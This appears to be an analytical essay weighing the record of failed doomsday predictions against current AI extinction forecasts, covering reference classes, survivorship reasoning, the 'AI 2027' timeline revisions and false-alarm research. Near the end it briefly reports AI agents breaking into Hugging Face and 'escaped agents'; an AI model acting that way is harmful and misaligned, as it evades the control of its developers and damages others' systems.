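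It is less clear that this was a confident prediction. The paper's subtitle makes the result conditional on the population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", but growth did not continue that way. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation only narrowed the date to an eleven-year range. He had trained as a magician, according to the historian MacEachern in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. Von Foerster defended the article against critics with a straight face, then never wrote about human population again. Yet textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation for two decades, usually at face value. Calling the paper a failed prophecy describes how people received it more than what it claimed.

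As a remedy, the paper called for cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Nobody has shown that the paper contributed much to this decline, and Ediev's explanation doesn't assume that it did.

Of the old predictions, this one is closest to the argument about AI, because both rely on a feedback loop. Von Foerster expected more people to produce better technology and so still more people, and Hubinger expects AI systems to help build better AI systems. Birchenall extends the warning to AI, saying that current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. A good fit to past data does little to rule out the mistake of assuming that growth will keep accelerating. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the population data with figures up to 2023, and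 the fast growth that began around 1700 still extrapolates to infinity, now in 2030.

The parallel with von Foerster's doomsday forecast is a reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive on the date a trend line suggests, but it has little bearing on what would happen if it did arrive. His forecast required population growth to continue without limit, whereas the AI forecast requires progress to continue only until machines are well ahead of people. If AI progress levelled off after that point, as population growth did, it could be too late to prevent extinction.

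### Famine, climate and the millennium bug

Ehrlich's predictions were much firmer. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in those decades, including in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, killed millions rather than hundreds of millions, and farmers elsewhere raised their yields faster than the population grew. His defenders cannot say that his warning prevented the disaster without conceding that he was wrong to rule out any rescue.

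Ehrlich never accepted that the book had failed. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, quotes him as saying that his basic claim was that population growth was "a major problem", and that 58 academies of science had agreed with him in 1994. That claim may be true, but it doesn't include a number of deaths or a decade. Readers who want to judge Ehrlich's forecasting have to check the predictions that included those details.

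Critics usually compile their lists by looking for failed predictions, so the lists cannot supply a base rate. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) were more systematic in *Apocalypse now?*, which collected 79 predictions of climate-related catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of these had passed their dates, and all 48 had failed. The other 31 were still open. The 48 failures amount to fewer than 48 independent tests, because the same people made some of the predictions and many relied on the same few ideas about how the climate would change. The paper also compared forecasts that admitted uncertainty with forecasts that didn't, which bears on how forecasters should express confidence.

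The millennium bug, or Y2K, had a fixed date. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, with unknown effects on banks, power stations and telephone networks. Christianity Today's *The Coming Secular Apocalypse* (1999) quoted a forecaster named Hyatt, who predicted a "digital hurricane" and thought the damage would likely fall between a brownout and a blackout. The magazine contrasted warnings like his with those of Edgar Whisenant and Harold Camping, who had both used the Bible to calculate dates for Christ's return. On 1 January 2000, a few systems failed, but nearly everything else worked.

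The Y2K bug was real, and programmers found and corrected it in a great many systems. People disagree about how much harm it would have done without the repairs, which cost governments and companies several hundred billion dollars. Critics of the spending point out that Italy, South Korea and other countries that did far less also had few failures, and that small firms that ignored the problem mostly had little trouble. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and bought systems that suppliers had already corrected, and that a small shop's computer is a poor guide to an electricity grid. The evidence suggests that much of the money was unnecessary, but how much harm the rest prevented is uncertain, so a count of failed predictions should mark Y2K as doubtful and leave it out of the total.

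### Fears about what technology does to society

Some lists of false alarms also include worries about novels, radio, television and video games. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Amy Orben called this pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". Parents and commentators become anxious about what a new technology is doing to the young. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has arrived and the cycle begins again.

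Orben's cycle concerns effects on minds and habits, where harm is gradual and hard to measure. The same is true of harm to jobs. In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Higgins (2026) argues that people have repeatedly expected machines to destroy livelihoods and have usually been wrong. He notes that machines replaced most farm labour without causing lasting mass unemployment. If he is right, this history is a reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment from AI. It is a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of extinction, because the economy adjusted through displaced farm workers looking for other work, and extinction would allow no such adjustment.

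Predictions that a technology will physically destroy civilisation have a shorter history. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds almost none during the Industrial Revolution. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. Popular fear of destruction by technology began after 1918, when people reasoned that weapons would keep getting more powerful. The essay traces this fear through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to AI. It argues that modern societies have a constant demand for such stories, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend.

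A demand for frightening stories would explain why many people repeat a warning whether or not it is true. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, attributes the present alarm to a mixture of end-times hysteria and hostility to machines. That could accurately describe some believers and still have no bearing on whether the forecast is correct.

### Warnings that came true and warnings that people acted on

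Some predictions of catastrophe have come true. Epidemiologists warned for years of a pandemic like the one that began in 2020. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, fought to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because he correctly expected its seals to fail. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* cites his case. The fears of the 1920s and 1930s were also partly right. Some writers expected bombers to destroy whole cities, and within twenty years bombers were doing so, although civilisation survived. Critics' lists of failed prophecies leave out such cases, which makes warnings look less reliable than they are.

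Other predictions failed because people took them seriously. This was a central topic at the conference that the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, organised for von Foerster's doomsday. The programme, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* (2026), listed discussion of the value and the nonsense in doomsday predictions, and of "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". Participants gave acid rain and the ozone layer as examples of successful warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). In both cases, evidence of damage was mounting and governments agreed to cut the pollution that caused it. Speakers also mentioned the pandemic models of 2020, whose worst figures were for a scenario in which people carried on as before.

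Anyone whose prediction failed could claim that the warning averted the disaster, so the claim needs its own evidence. There is plenty for the ozone layer. Chemists described in 1974 how chlorine from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere then peaked and began to fall, and the ozone layer started to recover. Researchers measured the cause, the damage and the effect of the remedy. Acid rain is similar, since power stations cut their sulphur emissions and the rain became less acidic. There is no comparable measurement of the remedy's effect for Y2K, and none of the three measurements exists for the famine Ehrlich predicted.

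Neither success involved an extinction forecast, so they give Coxon and Hubinger only limited support. Scientists could also measure the damage while it was still small, and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals at an acceptable cost. AI risk has no equivalent of either at present. Whether the ozone story is reassuring depends on whether one expects harm from AI to build up gradually or thinks superintelligence would leave no time to respond after the first serious harm.

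Mueller's essay relies most on the case of nuclear war, which can support either side. He quotes with approval a New York Times editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint is why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, then the people who demanded it may have helped. On this reading, the failure of Morgenthau's prediction doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, and his mistake was to say that nothing could be done. Soares could quote the same line from the editorial, since he is asking for a decision to restrain AI.

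### Choosing the cases to compare

Suppose that a critic has nevertheless compiled a fair list of 50 predictions of catastrophe, all of which failed. The simplest estimate of the chance that the next one comes true is zero out of 50, or 0%, but that would be overconfident, because a run of 50 failures is also quite likely if one such prediction in a hundred comes true. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out a better estimate in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n cases, the estimated probability that it happens in the next case is

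(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 50 cases, the rule gives 1/52, or about 1.9%. It assumes that the cases are alike and independent, and that every true rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand.

The result is well under Hubinger's 10%, but it depends heavily on how one counts the failures. With eight failures instead of 50, the rule would give exactly 10%. Fifty people who each predicted a nuclear war were all predicting the same war, and one could reasonably count them once. Palladium's opening list contains five threats before AI: nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming. Counting each as a single failure gives 1/7, or 14%, from much the same history. That figure is weak evidence too, because the rule gives 50% with no cases at all, so for a short list most of the answer comes from its starting assumption. Two of the five, nuclear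 war and global warming, also remain threats.

A sceptic and a forecaster can also choose quite different classes.

| Cases chosen as comparable | Record | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual predictions of catastrophe | 0 of 50, for illustration | 1.9% |
| Separate threats, each counted once | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| Major new technologies | 0 of 1,000, for illustration | 0.1% |
| Mammal species over a typical lifetime of about a million years | one extinction per million years | 0.001% per decade |
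| Species that met a more capable competitor | many extinctions, no agreed count | far higher |

The estimates range from one in a hundred thousand to possibly more than one half, and no formula can determine which row is right. The best one can do is ask which class shares the features that would cause the outcome. The figure for mammals covers natural causes such as climate shifts and disease, so it leaves out the danger from AI. Most new technologies could never have killed everyone, and adding more of them to the list, such as the dishwasher, lowers the rate without adding information. The competitor class includes the feature that worries Soares, an opponent that can outthink its victims. But companies design AI systems, test them and can switch them off, and no animal had that advantage over the humans who displaced it. People also remember the species that died out and overlook those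 that have done very well near humans, such as rats and pigeons.

Past predictions of catastrophe, by contrast, share a type of forecaster, a worried expert who assumes a trend will continue and underestimates how people will respond. Their record shows how often such experts are right, so anyone who has to rely on the experts' word without being able to check it has good reason to use it. Someone who can evaluate the argument about AI has less need of that record, just as a mechanic who has inspected a car has less need to know how often the seller has lied. AI researchers' forecasts about their own field are an even closer comparison, and some of those have already missed their dates.

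Mueller's joke about being 90% right illustrates how hard it is to refute a probability with a single outcome. Most predictions on these lists stated flatly that a disaster would happen, but Hubinger gave a probability, so one survival would hardly count against him. Fifty failed 10% forecasts would be strong evidence of exaggeration if they were independent and people could see the outcomes, because about five disasters would be expected and the chance of none would be only 0.5%. Extinction forecasts don't meet the second condition, because no one would be left to observe one that came true.

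### What survivors are able to see

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would be alive to read about it. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". PauseAI makes a similar point to its campaigners, conceding that everyone who has predicted the end of the world has been wrong so far but adding that people could never see an extinction before it was too late.

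Imagine 1,000 safe planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, followed over 50 periods. In each period, experts on every inhabited planet predict extinction. On the safe planets they are always mistaken, while on the dangerous ones each period carries a 5% chance that everyone dies. At the end, all of the safe planets are still inhabited, and so are about 77 of the dangerous ones, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.077. A historian on any of these 1,077 planets would find the same record of 50 failed predictions.

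Statisticians compare hypotheses with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Among planets that still have historians, the probability of finding 50 failed extinction predictions is 100% whether the planet is safe or dangerous. The ratio is therefore 1, and the record of failures favours neither hypothesis.

A serious objection is that the historian might notice that 1,000 of the 1,077 inhabited planets are safe and conclude that hers is about 93% likely to be one of them. The philosopher John Leslie illustrated this reasoning with a prisoner who is still alive after all fifty marksmen in a firing squad have fired. Although the prisoner could not have observed his own death, he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about when people may treat their own existence as evidence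 like this. Someone who agrees with Leslie can take some comfort from human survival, but that comfort comes from having outlived earlier dangers and would be just as great if nobody had predicted anything. It also applies only partly to AI, because no earlier period contained a machine more capable than people.

Predictions of lesser disasters don't have this problem. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions of others would have lived to record it. No one recorded such a famine, which is evidence against his judgment and, to a smaller degree, against that of other experts who reason as he did. The same holds for the predicted collapse of the banking system in January 2000 and for most of the 48 expired climate predictions. A sceptic should therefore build the list from predictions of famines, shortages, wars and breakdowns, and leave out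 predictions of extinction, even though those most resemble Hubinger's.

The lesser disasters can also be evidence of how dangerous the world is. If technology often came close to killing everyone, we would expect several accidents to have killed a tenth or a third of the population and left survivors to record them. Since 1914 there have been two world wars and several famines and pandemics, but no technological accident on that scale. This is some evidence against the idea that new technology tends to end in catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Soares and Hubinger expect the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet, and they too would predict no such catastrophe before those systems arrive.

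### How far the record should lower the estimate

Based on a list of 50 failed predictions of lesser disasters, the rule of succession supports a first guess of about 1.9% for the chance that a worried expert's next frightening forecast will come true. That guess should be lower for extinction, which is a far more extreme outcome than a famine, but it should also be adjusted upward because the list probably leaves out warnings that came true and includes some that people heeded.

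A listener who starts from a probability of 1/52, or odds of 1 to 51, updates by multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. To reach Hubinger's minimum of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, she needs evidence that is nearly six times as probable if AI is going to kill everyone by 2036 as if it isn't. To reach 50%, which Soares's forecast exceeds, she needs evidence with a ratio of 51. The history of failed predictions is therefore a much bigger obstacle for Soares's forecast than for Hubinger's.

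No list of old prophecies can settle whether AI research has produced evidence of even the weaker kind, because that is a question about AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is hard to interpret, since such incidents would be common both in a world heading for extinction and in one where developers learn from early failures and bring their systems under control. The likelihood ratio for that single event may therefore not be far above 1. A steady increase in such incidents despite serious efforts to stop them would be stronger evidence.

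Past failures cast the most doubt on predicted dates. Ehrlich and von Foerster each identified a real trend but misjudged how soon it would change. A listener who knows this history has good reason to doubt a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a particular year if it only extrapolates a trend, and to consider arrival within ten years much less likely than arrival within the century. She has much less reason to think superintelligence would be harmless whenever it arrived. Even if she only applies the rule to her list, she is left with a chance of about one in fifty.

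## What missed and moved dates do to credibility

AI researchers have been predicting when machines will match people since their field began, and the early dates were much too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 they were nowhere near it. The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 39 years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The missed date had not meant that no computer would ever beat the champion.

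Hinton, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10%, has also made a forecast that missed its date. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Those ten years are almost up, and hospitals still hire radiologists. Software has become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also weigh a patient's history, advise other doctors and answer for mistakes. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That seems fair, but he had reasoned from what a program could do with images to what would happen to a profession, and hospitals, regulators and patients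 slowed the change. Forecasting that AI will kill everyone within ten years requires a much larger inference of the same kind.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Twenty years is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will check. The paper also reported that experts' dates looked much like other people's, but in 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering around 20 years doesn't depend on that column. However, people who expect AI in two hundred years seldom publish a date, so the collection probably overrepresents people who expect it sooner.

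Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used trends in computing to estimate when AI would transform the economy. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found her close on spending and the price of computing. But she had estimated that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament also underestimated progress. In the other direction, Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as "mostly false". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters in a survey about 2025 expected too much on benchmarks. By early March 2026, however, a forecaster writing in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026)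 had found one of his January forecasts too cautious. This record supports allowing for large errors in either direction more than it supports routinely adding twenty years.

### The forecast behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is the easiest case to follow, because its old dates have been published along with the new ones. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises the scenario as one in which AI systems take over all coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, follows late that year. Kokotajlo, the lead author, was already known for a 2021 scenario about the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the new scenario, claimed that he "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's wins against people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he had expected,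 and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear.

The same launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing, meaning he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. By publication his median was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Both define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

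Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the supporting calculation, *Timelines Forecast*, alongside the story. They estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as there are human engineers. None of the forecasters thought this was more likely than not by the end of 2027. Lifland's overall median was 2030, with an 80% chance that the date fell between 2026 and some time after 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040, and three professional forecasters arrived at 2033.

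One of their methods extends a trend in the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best system managed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and the horizon was doubling about every four and a half months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work, or 250 hours. That is 1,000 times 15 minutes, which takes ten doublings because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At a steady pace, ten doublings take 45 months and end in December 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is

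4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 29 months

which ends in August 2027. If each takes 10% more time, the total is about 72 months, which ends in March 2031. This leaves out several adjustments in the full model, including the effect of AI on the speed of research. But it shows how a modest disagreement about the shape of a curve, which few data points can settle, moves the answer by three and a half years. Lifland, who thought the horizon might have to reach ten years, needed about six more doublings.

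A more elaborate model does not solve this problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable quantities in the successor model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, supplies the time-horizon data. According to its post, one of those quantities, which governs whether the doublings speed up, could probably by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

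The 2025 calculation also had mistakes. About a month after publication, Lifland changed the model in response to criticism, which moved its two medians from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. The authors later found that their code had overstated how much early AI tools would speed up research, making the date in one version about nine months too early. They logged both corrections on the page.

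### Later dates, then earlier ones

Through 2025 both men pushed back their AGI dates. Except for April 2026, the medians below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 medians are calculated from the shift of about a year and a half in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
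|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 early in the year, 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the delay around the turn of the year. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's text as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc.'s headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". He had not predicted this, since people survive until 2030 even in the story's worse ending. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for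 superintelligence, seven years after the date in the story.

The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared different statistics. The scenario's 2027 was the mode, or most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to an arrival before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 70% chance to a later arrival, and her median is 2029. A journalist who compares that most likely year with her median will report a delay even if her forecast has not changed. The articles also attributed a date to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, which the group's website displayed by default.

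These complaints are correct, but the real delay was still substantial. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years in nine months. The year in the title was also earlier than either man's median at publication. As the AI Futures Project pointed out, the scenario itself stressed uncertainty several times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced a copy of the story with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". But people who knew only the title would not have seen these caveats.

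Three months later the dates moved forward again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for that work, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the faster time-horizon trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, this new judgment about what an automated coder requires accounts for about six months, a substantial part of the revision.

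### Grading the scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%.

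The 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the authors didn't want one subject to dominate. The lowest score was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research. One of the graders, replying to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, explained that they had changed their minds mostly about how large the uplift had been at the start, and less about how fast it was growing.

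By August 2026 the grade had risen. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, while 60% would bring it in early 2028. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of predictions. The new grading dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, but it also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. The group conceded other misses, including a chapter in which China merges its AI projects under state control.

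An outsider might reasonably want someone other than the forecasters to grade the story. Still, if events are moving at 75% of the speed it predicted, it is a better forecast than most people would have expected from its reception. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". However, the grades cover the story's technology and business much better than its ending. Another reader of the grading pointed out that nobody can score claims about whether AI shares its makers' aims until something goes wrong. Someone who accepts the 75% figure has therefore learned a good deal about how quickly the story's machines may arrive, but very little about whether they would kill anyone.

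### Revision and evasion

A forecaster who learns something relevant and doesn't change her forecast is ignoring evidence. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov and colleagues found that the more accurate participants in forecasting tournaments revised often and by small amounts. But to someone who hears only the headlines, such revisions look much like those of a prophet who postpones the date each time it approaches.

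Even a forecaster who never changes her mind may have to move her date. Suppose she thinks the chance of AGI arriving is 10% every year. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years, so in January 2025 her median is the middle of 2031. If 2025 passes without AGI, her median becomes the middle of 2032, although she still gives 10% to every year. An evasive forecaster's date would also move a year later each year, so readers can't tell the two apart from the date alone. Kokotajlo's median slipped much faster than that in 2025, so he did change his mind.

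If a forecaster's dates always move the same way over a long period, for the same sort of reason, she could have predicted the next move and should have made it already. Lifland failed this test between 2021 and early 2025, when every recorded revision moved his AGI date earlier. He says he started with a late date because he had assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early ones. Many sceptics discount these people's forecasts for the same reason. Since early 2025, both men have moved their dates in both directions.

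In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, about ten years away. In January 2026, his median for AGI was December 2030, about five years away. The two events differ somewhat, but his forecasts don't show the classic sign of evasion, a date that stays twenty years away decade after decade.

The forecasts became harder to refute in August 2026, when the authors began forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments intervene or companies slow down, and the automated coder arrives in 2032, that delay won't count against a median of 2028. The condition is reasonable, because predicting a technology is a different task from predicting legislation, and the 2025 calculation had a similar one. But anyone who wants to hold the authors to a date now has to decide whether the condition held, and people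 will disagree about that. The same delay would still count against an unconditional extinction forecast such as Hubinger's.

Kokotajlo also reported that he was somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating the date, based on coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same result. The authors acknowledge in a note to the update that they may have been biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs. The agreement is weaker evidence if the same person chose the inputs for all three methods.

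Some critics call the forecasters a doomsday cult, as the Issues & Insights editorial did in its headline. The comparison often draws on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group who expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, members became keener to win converts after the flood failed to come. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the date, and that afterwards its leader recanted and the group broke up. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group, even faking psychic messages. If Kelly is right, the best-known case of believers growing more fervent after a failed date is not good evidence about how AI forecasters, or anyone else, would respond to one.

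### What ten years of survival would show

Most of the extinction forecasts that attracted attention in September 2026 run to about 2036. If humanity is still alive then, that should count more against a forecaster who gave extinction a high probability than against one who gave it a low probability.

A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year, because (1 − 0.0105)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Someone who believes this forecast sees a 0.90 probability of surviving the ten years, while a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% sees a probability of 0.999. Survival therefore multiplies the odds of the 10% forecast against the sceptic's by 0.90/0.999, or about 0.90. The same calculation works for bolder forecasts.

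| Ten-year forecast of extinction | Constant yearly chance | Its odds against a 0.1% forecast after one year of survival | After ten years of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | × 0.99 | × 0.90 |
| 50% | 6.7% | × 0.93 | × 0.50 |
| 95% | 25.9% | × 0.74 | × 0.05 |

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction within a decade at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. A listener who at first thinks they are equally likely to be right should still give the forecaster about a 47% chance after ten years of survival. If the forecaster had said 95%, she should give him less than 5%. People would have to survive about 28 decades, with the risk unchanged, to discredit the 10% figure as thoroughly as one decade discredits the 95% figure.

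The risk probably wouldn't be the same every year. Hubinger expects the danger to come from superintelligence, so he would put little of his 10% in the next year or two, and an uneventful 2027 would be even weaker evidence against his forecast than the table suggests. Soares gives more than 50%, so survival to 2036 would at least halve the odds of his forecast against the sceptic's, unless governments had imposed the halt he asks for. He could then say that the halt had removed the cause.

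Audiences may ignore these differences. If a newspaper could write that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, another could write the same about Hubinger in 2036, and readers would judge him as wrong as someone who had said doom was certain. The correct calculation also benefits forecasters, and sceptics are entitled to resent that, because the passing of time does so little to discredit a 10% forecast that a person could make one carelessly and never lose credibility for it.

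It is therefore more useful to check the steps along the way. Suppose a listener sees a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of extinction by then. Her overall forecast of extinction is 10%. She learns that AI is progressing more slowly than she thought and lowers the first figure to 35%. The missed dates don't change the 20%, so her overall forecast falls to 7%. If progress then speeds up, as it did in early 2026, she should raise it again.

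A delay also matters less to someone worried about the outcome than to someone betting on the year. On its site, the New England Skeptical Society (The NESS, 2026) asks readers whether adding 20 years to the "AI 2027" scenario makes them feel much better. A 20-year delay would refute any short-term forecast, but it would also give researchers far longer to find a way to control such AI systems, so a person might feel somewhat better.

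### Evidence on false alarms

A missed date could make listeners stop responding to warnings, whether or not it should. Most of the field evidence on this false-alarm effect comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado, a share researchers call the false-alarm ratio.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with high and low false-alarm ratios, using regression to hold other conditions constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so it is an inference that more people ignored them where false alarms were more common. If that inference is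 right, the effect is serious, but people were still far from ignoring warnings altogether.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found that the county's ratio did not predict protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common even said that they were more likely to take shelter. Self-reports are a weaker measure than deaths, since people can easily say they would go to the basement without doing it. Both studies found that residents had little idea how often their local warnings were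 false.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the rate of false alarms between groups. Over many simulated nights, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads after seeing a forecast of the overnight temperature and advice from a computer aid. Leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants made worse decisions when the advice had a very high rate of false alarms and also when it had a very low one. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect their compliance with the advice or the quality of their decisions. Adding a numerical probability of freezing improved both.

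Working out when to salt shows why the number helps. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000. Salting then pays whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. At a 20% chance, salting is the right decision, even though it will prove unnecessary on four nights out of five. A participant who sees only the advice may count the nights without a freeze as the aid's mistakes, while one who has seen "20%" knows to expect them. The same reasoning applies to a warning of a 10% chance of extinction.

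Not all of this evidence applies to AI. Residents of Oklahoma or Alabama hear many tornado warnings in a lifetime and learn the outcome of each within the hour, and LeClerc and Joslyn's participants got feedback night after night. A forecast of extinction by 2036 offers no such repeated feedback. The required response also differs. Sheltering takes a family half an hour, while halting AI development would cost companies and their customers a great deal, so one failed forecast might weaken support for a halt more than a false tornado alarm weakens people's willingness to shelter. However, Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998), which studied a rarer kind of warning, found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether residents evacuated the next time. South Carolina had ordered people to leave the coast for two hurricanes in 1996, and both came ashore further north.

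There is no comparable experiment on AI forecasts. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose ten points after December 2025, a period that began with headlines about the delayed timeline. News of faster progress and escaped agents could easily have hidden a false-alarm effect, so the rise shows only that the delay did not stop awareness from growing. Residents in the tornado surveys misjudged their local false-alarm ratio, so the public's impression of AI forecasters probably depends more on headlines than on the forecasters' record.

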